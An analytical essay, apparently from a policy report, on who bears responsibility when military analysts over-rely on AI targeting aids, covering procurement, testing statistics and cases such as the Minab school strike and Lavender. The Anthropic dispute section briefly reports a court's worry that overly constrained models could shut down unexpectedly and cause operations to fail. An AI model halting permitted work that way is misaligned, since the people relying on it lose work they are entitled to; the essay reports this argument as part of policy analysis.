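The customer formally writes the requirement and the developer builds to it, but companies often do much of the writing, as RCA did for Aegis. If a requirement leaves out the operator, either side could have corrected the omission, and each can argue that the other was better placed to do so.

Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame suggest three questions about the customer and the developer. Who knew how operators would behave, or could have found out? Who could have changed the system or the way people worked with it? What would that change have cost?

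### The case for the customer

An army that buys the vehicle-labelling software knows how many analysts work each shift, how much training they have had and how many contacts they must review in an hour. It also knows the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, and so whether a confirmed "military" label leads to another check or to a missile strike. The developer knows little of this unless the army shares it. The army also sets the pace and the training, and the developer cannot change either.

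Developers may not know how their products are used after delivery. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

A fairly small trial would show the army how its analysts behave. Suppose it wants to know what share of wrong labels they accept, to within about five percentage points. If the true share is near 20%, it has to watch them handle about 250 wrong labels. An analyst who sees 40 contacts an hour, 5% of them mislabelled, meets two wrong labels an hour, so the trial would take about 125 hours of analysts' time, or more if some analysts are much more careful than others. A company would have to borrow the analysts to run the same trial.

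Skipping this kind of work can be expensive. In 2021 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for IVAS, a headset that overlays digital information on a soldier's view. *The Business of Military AI*, a report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recounts what followed. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset in battle. The next year, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from it. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion. Discomfort is a different problem from over-reliance, but only the customer can decide how much of either is acceptable.

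A customer that leaves out requirements may be unable to hold its suppliers to account. This happened with suppliers' weekly deliveries to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme, which is similar to the vehicle software because it finds potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Agency officials told GAO, for the April 2026 study of AI purchases, that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as fast as possible. They are now adding metrics and requirements for the model's performance before they award follow-on contracts, though these may still cover only the machine.

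The customer tends to lack technical expertise. Officials at all five agencies that GAO consulted had trouble getting access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers, and some considered them critical for defining requirements. An office without such specialists can state the pace of its operators' work but may not know which of the model's mistakes to worry about.

### The case for the developer

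The developer trained the model, watched it fail in testing and chose what appears on the analyst's screen. If the software mistakes water tankers for missile carriers at dusk, the company's engineers may be the only people who have seen it happen. The army cannot ask for a warning about an error it doesn't know about, but the company could add one with little extra work while it was still designing the screen.

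Customers cannot rely on suppliers to volunteer such facts. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets covering topics such as how they evaluated their systems. According to the Brennan Center, the unit found a year later that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". A developer that withholds information needed to draft a requirement can hardly defend itself by saying that it only built what the customer ordered.

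Recent contracts make it harder for either the customer or the developer to plead ignorance. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on the agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and give them data for testing models on military tasks. In return, the companies must give it forecasts of the risks their models might pose. An amendment from February 2026 lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside military users, including in combatant commands. An engineer working beside the analysts could notice them confirming labels without looking. The government redacted much of the paperwork, so it is unclear whether any company has forecast over-reliance.

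The main argument against having developers write the requirement is that they have a product to sell. A developer that drafts the limit on over-reliance has a reason to choose one that its product already meets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies' risk forecasts have so far offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to do the work. Goussac and Boulanin warn that close collaboration with suppliers could let industry shape military requirements.

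Competition also discourages developers from including operator trials that the customer did not request. A bidder that includes them has to charge for them, and may lose to one that leaves them out. Only the customer can remove that disadvantage, by requiring the same trials from every bidder.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Boeing did study how operators would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX airliner, but it got the answer wrong. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In its hazard analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it promptly, either with the ordinary controls or with an existing emergency procedure. It therefore rated the hazard well below catastrophic.

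Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots would respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS, but it did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause one. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and set off several other alerts. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots.

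Boeing had reason to expect that pilots might respond too slowly when MCAS activated by mistake. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing could also have changed the design, as it did after the crashes, when it made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how far the software could move the nose. The airlines could hardly have asked for these changes beforehand, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

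Even so, the customers influenced the design because they wanted to save on training. Airlines preferred an aircraft that pilots of older 737s could fly without new simulator training, and Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest's price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. An army that asks for software its analysts can use "with no additional training" puts similar pressure on a developer.

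The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the risk of letting the developer alone settle questions about operators. Boeing had the expertise and the data, but nobody outside the company tested its assumption about how pilots would respond with ordinary airline crews facing the full set of alerts. The crashes were not a case of automation bias, because the pilots were fighting the automation.

### How the answer changes with the kind of purchase

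| | System built to a military specification | Commercial product adopted as it is | Software updated continuously |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows | The customer knows the work; the developer discovers the failures as it builds | The developer knows the product, mostly from other users | The developer knows what each update changes; the customer sees how operators react |
| Who can change it | Both | The developer can change the product; the customer can change the training and pace, or refuse to buy | Both, if the contract lets the customer test and reject updates |
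| When change is cheapest | Before design begins | Before purchase | Before each release |

When a system is built to order, the customer has the main duty to write the requirement, because it is paying for the design and changing a screen is cheapest before anyone builds it. The developer should still object when it sees a gap, as the engineer Matt Jaffe did at RCA over the missing altitude indicator.

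A commercial product exists before anyone in the military has written a requirement for it. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies and found that companies sometimes supplied AI that the agency had not specifically required. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that no requirement had called for. GAO's other example was medical software with AI features for the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO notes that buying this way gets upgrades to users faster, but that leaving out contract terms on AI raises the risk of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable over time.

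Both examples are civilian, only four of the 13 purchases were the Pentagon's, and GAO did not choose a representative sample. But an army could easily end up in the same position. A supplier might add automatic vehicle labels to a mapping tool that analysts already use. Nobody would have written a requirement for the labels, let alone for how often analysts may accept a wrong one. The developer knows the product best, but it designed the screen for other people's work. The army may be unable to afford a redesign, but it can leave the labels switched off until it has tested them with its own analysts. The army is responsible for deciding whether its analysts can use the product safely at the pace they work.

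Ukraine takes off-the-shelf buying further. According to Goussac and Boulanin, its military units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online market called Brave1. A unit that buys this way knows its operators better than a ministry does, but probably lacks the means to investigate how a model fails. It has to rely on the developer and the state's review, and little is public about how that review works.

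Continuous updates make a requirement go out of date. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth bought AI as an ongoing service. Suppose an update halves the vehicle software's errors but moves its confidence display to a second screen. The developer knows about both changes but may see only an improvement. The army can find out that analysts have stopped checking only if it looks. The contract therefore has to specify what each side must do before every release.

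A customer can easily lose the right to require testing when it first buys a system. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, so they could not require the supplier to test it after the award. Users may also discover a model's failures before the developer does. Another FEMA team found that software for assessing storm and flood damage had trouble telling different kinds of dwelling apart. The team gave the supplier feedback but kept no record of the problem for colleagues elsewhere.

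### How the European Union divides the duty

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to both the provider, the company that develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These correspond roughly to the developer and the customer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

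None of this binds an army that buys the vehicle software, because the act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act is still a useful comparison, and a developer that sells similar software to civilian customers may have to do some of the design work anyway.

This division fits the causes of over-reliance poorly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the only explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls the workload, the working environment and much of the training, yet Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read Article 26 together with the article that sets the provider's duty, so that deployers must also make their staff aware of the bias as far as they control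 its causes. Until a court or a standard settles the matter, a deployer could argue that it has no such duty.

They also fear that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to put a notice in the manual, and argue that it should require measures that actually reduce over-reliance. Skitka's finding that an instruction to verify had no effect supports their concern. Naming only one kind of mistake creates another risk. A provider that must guard against over-reliance has an incentive to design a system whose overseers reject its output too often, since the deployer and the people affected by its decisions suffer the consequences. A military contract could avoid this by limiting both kinds of error.

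### Developers who limit how customers use their products

A developer can also refuse to allow uses of its product that it considers unsafe. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term in February. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

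Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The reliability argument is generally the developer's strongest, since the company that trains a model is well placed to know how it fails. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Another argument for the Pentagon is democratic, that an elected government rather than a company should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out.

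Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the parallel designation, made under a different law, as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, and in November Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

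Neither of Anthropic's limits addresses over-reliance, because they prohibit certain purposes and do not affect how carefully people check Claude's output when they use it for others. If people approved each target that Claude reportedly generated for the Iran campaign, that was probably not "autonomous" warfare, and the limits would not have helped an analyst who had seconds to check a wrong target. OpenAI told The Intercept that its Pentagon agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The ban on automated decisions might come closer to addressing over-reliance, depending on how much human checking stops a decision from being "automated". The government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract.

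The dispute could still affect operators indirectly. Anthropic has argued that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer worried about such punishment might hesitate to insist on a mandatory pause before analysts can confirm a label, because the pause slows analysts down and could look like one more restriction from a supplier. If the customer writes the pause into the requirement, nobody can object that a company has imposed it on the armed forces.

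In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman raises the wider problem that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. Whether analysts get enough time to check a target may then depend on who negotiated the contract.

### A shared duty, and the objection to it

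The main argument for a shared duty is that each side has information or resources the other lacks. For the vehicle software, the developer could have to give the army a list of the conditions in which the model fails and any evidence it has of how people respond to the display. If the draft requirement omitted the analysts, the developer would have to point this out in writing before signing. The army would state the planned pace of work, set the limit on over-reliance, supply analysts for the trial and pay for it. A developer that hid the problem with water tankers at dusk would then have broken a specific promise, whatever tests a court might apply to its liability.

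In all three of their recommendations, Goussac and Boulanin ask states to act first. States should write their legal obligations and their commitments on responsible military AI into their purchasing procedures, and publish what they expect of suppliers in terms as specific as acceptable error rates and testing protocols. They should also include procurement in international talks on military AI, because each state is now working out these questions alone. A limit on over-reliance would fit well among the published expectations, and every bidder would then know about it before setting a price.

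The objection is that people neglect duties they share, because each person does less when someone else might act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Institutions can behave in a similar way, as RCA and the Navy did over the altitude indicator. Goussac and Boulanin warn that rapid, repeated purchasing could fragment accountability if nobody has made clear who is responsible for what. The Brennan Center notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not specify who will be accountable when such weapons cause unlawful harm.

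Splitting the work into separate tasks answers part of this objection, because someone is then responsible for each omission, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined result is a safe system. The developer might deliver an honest list of failures and the army might run a proper trial that still leaves out footage shot at dusk. A named official on the customer's side should be responsible for the combined result, because only the customer can bring together the developer's knowledge and the operators' experience and refuse to put the system into service. The official would need the authority to delay a release, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models.

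## Why do tests miss over-reliance, and why is it hard to prove afterwards?

The official who decides whether to put a system into service depends on test results, and testers mostly measure what the requirement specifies. If the requirement for the vehicle-labelling software is only that 95% of labels be correct, a test team can run the software on footage with known answers and count the mistakes without involving any analysts. Even if the team does this perfectly, it won't measure how many wrong labels analysts accept.

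### How tests follow from requirements

Testers usually base the test plan on the requirements. For each requirement, they choose a measure, a pass mark, the test conditions and the data to collect, so anything the requirements leave out tends to be missing from the plan. Even a trial with real analysts may not reveal over-reliance. If the army wants to know only whether analysts can process 40 contacts an hour, the data collectors will count finished contacts. Unless asked, they won't store the software's label beside the analyst's answer, and without both, nobody can calculate the over-reliance rate later.

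Operational testing should catch more over-reliance, because a tester who sees analysts confirm labels without checking them can report it. But if the requirement sets no limit on over-reliance, the programme manager can reply that the software passed everything the army asked for and that a fix would be a new requirement, priced separately.

### What the Pentagon advises its testers

In 2024 the Pentagon's CDAO issued a framework for testing human systems integration in AI. It is one of four frameworks, and the others cover the AI model, its integration into a larger system, and operational testing. Test teams can at least see from the separate framework for the operator that a good model score doesn't show how people will use the system.

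The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises recommended actions on human systems integration for a programme's test strategy. It also lists "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming among the areas to test during development, to avoid expensive rework. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. An analyst with calibrated trust would accept most labels on clear daytime footage but check more of the labels on footage shot at dusk if the software performs worse on it.

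Testers can't measure over-reliance with a questionnaire alone. The students in Skitka's flying experiment underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. A test of calibrated trust has to record what people do when the system is wrong.

The guidebook also says that testers should help the people who write requirements. It distinguishes between requirements that are testable in principle and those that a team can test with a workable programme. A 20% ceiling on over-reliance is easily testable in principle, but testing it can take many trials. The first edition leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI for later editions, so it gives little help with a language model like Claude.

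A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature. However, it excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it does not cover the vehicle software. It also says that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. With a decision-support system, a person formally stays in control, so the responsibility appears to stay with the user, even if the user has only seconds to look.

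None of this advice is compulsory, so a programme manager who is short of time can ignore all three documents without breaking a rule. The second guidebook states that it "is not a directive". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the Pentagon's test guidance in general as optional, and that guidance includes the 2024 framework.

### Weak test policies and a smaller test office

GAO compared the policies that do bind programmes with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting feedback from users throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices. Those for major programmes and the faster "middle tier", which together account for most of the Pentagon's weapons spending, largely did not. GAO also reviewed eight weapons programmes and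 found the practices missing from key documents such as test strategies.

Early and repeated trials help detect over-reliance because people take time to stop checking. Analysts who try new software for an afternoon while testers watch will probably look harder at each label than they would in their third month. User feedback alone can't reveal the problem, because an analyst who has wrongly confirmed a bus as a troop carrier doesn't know about the mistake and may report that the software is excellent.

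The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO reviewed weapons programmes, so its worst findings may not apply to the vehicle software, which an army could buy under the better software policy.

Meanwhile the Pentagon was shrinking DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing and by law approves the operational test plans of major programmes. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff, leaving it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. In a second memo that November, he told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so that weapons would arrive sooner.

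Hegseth had reason to be impatient. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years in 2019. But GAO attributes much of the trouble to unrealistic plans that testing exposes. If so, less testing would not fix the plans. GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon months before the November memo and did not assess the memo's effects. Nobody has shown that the cuts let a bad system through, and the armed services do most of the testing themselves. For over-reliance, the cuts probably remove an outside office with the standing to ask for an operator trial that the requirement had left out.

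### How many wrong outputs a test needs

A trial can reveal over-reliance only when the software is wrong, and good software is rarely wrong. In a trial of 200 contacts with software that is wrong 5% of the time, analysts will see about 10 wrong labels. If they accept two, the measured rate is 20%, which just meets the ceiling in the sample requirement. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 3% to 56%. Analysts who really accepted 40% of wrong labels would still accept two or fewer out of 10 about one time in six.

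To estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, testers need about this many wrong outputs:

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) / *d*²

Measuring a rate near 18%, roughly that of the civilians in the aircraft test, to within five percentage points requires 227 wrong labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, the test needs some 4,500 contacts to produce that many. If the developer improves the software until only 1% are wrong, the same test needs 22,700 contacts, or nearly 570 hours of analysts' time.

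The formula treats every wrong label as a test of a different person. In practice each analyst sees several, and some analysts are far more careful than others. Skitka's students followed 65% of their wrong instructions. If every student had been equally likely to follow each one, about 8% would have followed all six, but nearly a quarter did. Those results fit a correlation of roughly 0.25 between any two answers by the same student. If analysts vary as much and each works one four-hour shift containing eight wrong labels, testers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.25, or 2.75. They would then need about 620 wrong labels, 78 analysts and 12,500 contacts.

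Testing the same ten analysts for longer does not solve this. However many contacts they review, the margin for analysts in general stays at about 12 percentage points or more, because ten people are a small sample of the software's future users.

An army needs fewer contacts if it tests only whether analysts accept less than 20% of wrong labels. Leaving aside differences between analysts, a group that accepts none of 14 wrong labels has shown this with 95% confidence, and 14 wrong labels take only 280 contacts. But a group with a true rate of 10%, well within the limit, would fail such a test about three times in four. Giving that group an 80% chance of passing takes about 90 wrong labels, or 1,800 contacts. This is feasible for one version of the software in one set of conditions, but repeating it by night, in a city and after each monthly update is much harder.

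### Planted errors and operators' trust

Testers can get more evidence per hour by planting errors (seeding). If they make a quarter of the labels wrong, they can collect 227 wrong labels from about 900 contacts instead of 4,500. But wrong labels would then be far more common than in service, so analysts would check more often and the measured rate of over-reliance would be lower than the rate in service.

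Planting a few errors over a long period disturbs trust much less. If an army adds ten wrong labels for every 1,000 ordinary contacts, the error rate analysts see rises only from 5% to about 6%. Twenty analysts who each review 160 contacts a day would see 227 planted errors in about a week. This gives a fair estimate for those twenty people, though not for everyone who might replace them. The army also knows the right answer for every planted error, but often doesn't for real ones.

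The effect on trust also depends on whether analysts learn that they missed a planted error. Those told immediately learn that the software can be wrong and that someone is checking, and will probably look harder next time, while those who never hear about it have no reason to change. Because the resulting figure comes from analysts working with planted errors, it remains valid if the army keeps planting them in service, but will be too optimistic if the army stops once the software has passed.

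Too many planted errors can lead analysts to reject correct labels, so testers have to count correct labels rejected as well as wrong labels accepted. Analysts may also begin to treat every odd label as a drill and reject it without reporting a real software fault.

The planted errors have to include ones that are hard to spot, because catching an obvious error, such as a bus labelled as a tank in bright daylight, makes operators look more vigilant than they are. If the software draws on a database, testers should also plant records that were correct ten years ago and are now wrong.

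### What an inquiry would have to show

After a mistaken strike, investigators can often establish that the system gave a wrong output and that an operator approved it. To show that over-reliance caused the deaths, they also need to know what the operator saw, what the operator would have done without the system, and how often the operator had accepted its errors before.

The second of these is the hardest to establish, because people also make mistakes without machines. The experiments described earlier indicate how much this matters, since each compared people who had a failing aid with people who had none or an ordinary checklist. Dividing the increase in the error rate by the error rate with the aid gives the share of those errors that the aid explains, assuming a failing aid never prevents a mistake someone would have made alone.

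| Mistake | Rate without the aid | Rate when the aid failed | Share the aid explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students overlooked a flight event | 3% | 41% | 93% |
| Medical students withheld a safe drug after a false alarm | 7% | 64% | 89% |
| Pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| Medical students missed a dangerous prescription | 49% | 78% | 37% |

One medical student in the last row missed a dangerous prescription after the software gave no warning. The student relied on the software, and the patient would have come to harm, but the student would more likely than not have missed the prescription anyway. An investigator who knew only what happened in that one case could not tell whether relying on the software caused the mistake.

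An operator's past record would help show whether they relied too much on the system. An operator who caught 18 of the last 20 wrong outputs probably missed this one because it was unusually convincing, while one who accepted 18 of the 20 had probably stopped checking or had never had the means to check. But armies rarely have such records, because an error that nobody notices looks the same in the files as a correct decision.

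### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, and none is final. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Air Force Times, satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school was inside the Guard's compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

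American investigators had reached a preliminary finding on the strike on a school in Iran by March. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, describes the strike as a "targeting error" by the US military. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against newer imagery, and that the investigators looked into whether AI models or other data programs were to blame.

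In September the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring compound as the cause of the damage, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This fits the preliminary finding, since someone who believes an outdated record will aim at the building deliberately. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report.

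The military's use of AI in the wider campaign is well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month. The role of the language model Claude is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate targets, while the Oman Observer reports that Claude does not directly create them.

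Accounts of what happened with this target differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades. On this account, analysts had missed the changes in satellite images or failed to enter the school in the database, and the people who reviewed the list in the last day or two had little reason to doubt it. The account also says that the military was using AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, and that a better automated search might have found the school.

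Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They agreed that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility. But they said that Maven then recommended attacking the school on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

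Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke after it had gathered more evidence. But they were anonymous, and people under scrutiny may find it convenient to blame software. The two accounts are largely compatible if Maven passed on an outdated record as a recommendation and people approved it. In that case, AI contributed to the strike in the weak sense that it was one step in the process.

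It is much harder to show that over-reliance on Maven caused the deaths. Even if some staff trusted Maven too much, nobody has publicly shown that the people who approved this target were among them, or that they would have rejected it if the same record had reached them on a plain list. Someone might have found the school's website if they had had hours instead of minutes. But the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 without an AI recommending the target, because its databases had the embassy at an old address.

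The Pentagon's staff cuts are another possible explanation for the error. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon has cut about 90% of its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one before "a handful" of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike. They might have caught the error whether or not Maven had recommended the target.

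Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated target intelligence. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so its version needs confirmation. If it is right, the system did flag the weakness, and the question becomes why commanders went ahead. A commander may have read the warning and accepted the risk, or clicked past it along with hundreds of other warnings.

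The Pentagon could answer some of this. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had released no results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared in July. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, which few people had disputed. In late November O'Connor was still citing former officials, who said that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

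A system that lists a site as military because the database calls it military is performing as programmed, and it would pass a test that used an accurate database. Ordinary trials would be unlikely to reveal the danger. If one target record in 1,000 were badly out of date, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include about 13 outdated records, but a trial with 200 targets would have an 82% chance of including none. Testers would have to plant outdated records to find out whether anyone noticed them.

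### Conflicting accounts of Lavender

Israel's Lavender system raises the same difficulty, with even less agreement about what the software did. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published *'Lavender'*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them. The army had manually checked several hundred of its results and found about 90% of them correct. After that, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

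The Israeli army disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides accept that Lavender existed and that intelligence staff used its information. They disagree about whether it picked out suspects and whether the independent examination took place. If the officers are right, the army measured the machine's error rate fairly well, since a sample of 300 would put it at 10%, give or take about three points, but did not measure how often officers accepted those errors. Checking that a suspect is a man catches only the errors in which the suspect is a woman, so the over-reliance rate for men misidentified as militants would have been close to 100%. The procedure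 would produce that rate whatever the officers thought of the machine.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, the number of deaths caused this way is unknown. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and it may have found some of the same people through other intelligence. The officers' interviews also do not show how many mistakes the army would have made using a slower process without Lavender.

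### Which records would settle these questions

| What an inquiry needs to know | Records that would help | Minab | Lavender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator saw | A copy of each screen, with the date of the underlying data and every warning | Whether Maven recommended the school, and whether a warning appeared | Whether officers saw a score, a list of names or only raw intelligence |
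| What the operator would have done unaided | The operator's own answer, entered before the recommendation appeared | Whether reviewers had already accepted the old record | Whether an independent examination took place |
| How often the operator had accepted errors | Results on planted errors, and later corrections of real ones | How often reviewers caught outdated records | How often officers rejected a wrong identification |

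The first row is the easiest to fill, because software can store screens automatically. But a log records only that an image was open, not whether anyone looked at it. An approval after four seconds may mean that the operator never checked, or that the same operator had studied the target for an hour the day before. Investigators have to link all the decisions about one target, including those made in other programs or by telephone.

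If the system showed its recommendation first, nobody can reconstruct the second row afterwards. The nearest substitute is to rerun the decision with other people. An inquiry could give 40 analysts the case, hidden among ordinary ones, and show the recommendation to half of them. If 15 of 20 approved the target with the recommendation and 6 of 20 without it, the recommendation probably mattered. If 15 of 20 approved it either way, the old record was enough to mislead them. This test works badly for a famous case like Minab, because analysts would recognise it, and it doesn't reproduce the pressure of a war's first day.

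These logs also record mainly what operators did, so an inquiry based only on them will tend to find operators at fault. To judge whether anyone else was at fault, investigators need the staffing plan, the orders that set the pace, the requirement and its earlier drafts, the test reports, and any warnings the developer sent. Those documents would show who knew that a reviewer would have only minutes, and whether anyone had asked what reviewers would miss in that time.

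## Is the operator or the commander to blame?

The first names investigators find in the log of a mistaken strike are usually those of the people who approved it. In the example of the water company's van, these are the analyst who confirmed the "missile carrier" label and the commander who approved the strike. Neither wrote the requirement or designed the screen, but on the day they were best placed to stop the attack.

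### The case against the operator

Armed forces insist that people make these decisions. In a March 2026 post quoted by Georgetown University's CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. If that is true, the analyst who confirmed the label had real power and should have to explain how they used it. The army trained the analyst to recognise vehicles and gave them the authority to reject any label. It put a person in the post because the software makes mistakes, so an analyst who confirms labels without looking has failed at the job's main task.

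Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. They associate this with negligence, and think it may be a moral failure when the stakes are high. In strong automation bias, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, an analyst might open a second image, see the water company's name on the van, and still confirm the label, assuming the software knew better. The analyst looked at the evidence but gave up the judgement that the job required.

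Both definitions assume that contrary evidence was available. An analyst who had only the label and one blurred image fits neither definition.

### Knowledge and control

Whether an operator could foresee the harm and act differently depends largely on decisions that other people made during the purchase.

An operator's knowledge depends partly on the display and partly on what the army says about the software's errors. Suppose the army tells its analysts, truthfully, that the software is right 95% of the time with military and civilian vehicles alike. In a district where 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, the software will correctly label about 48 of them as military. It will also label about 48 of the 950 civilian vehicles as military, so half of its "military" labels will be wrong. An analyst told "95%" would reasonably expect one in twenty of those labels to be wrong. The analyst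 could not easily work out the true figure, but the people who tested the software and planned its use could have.

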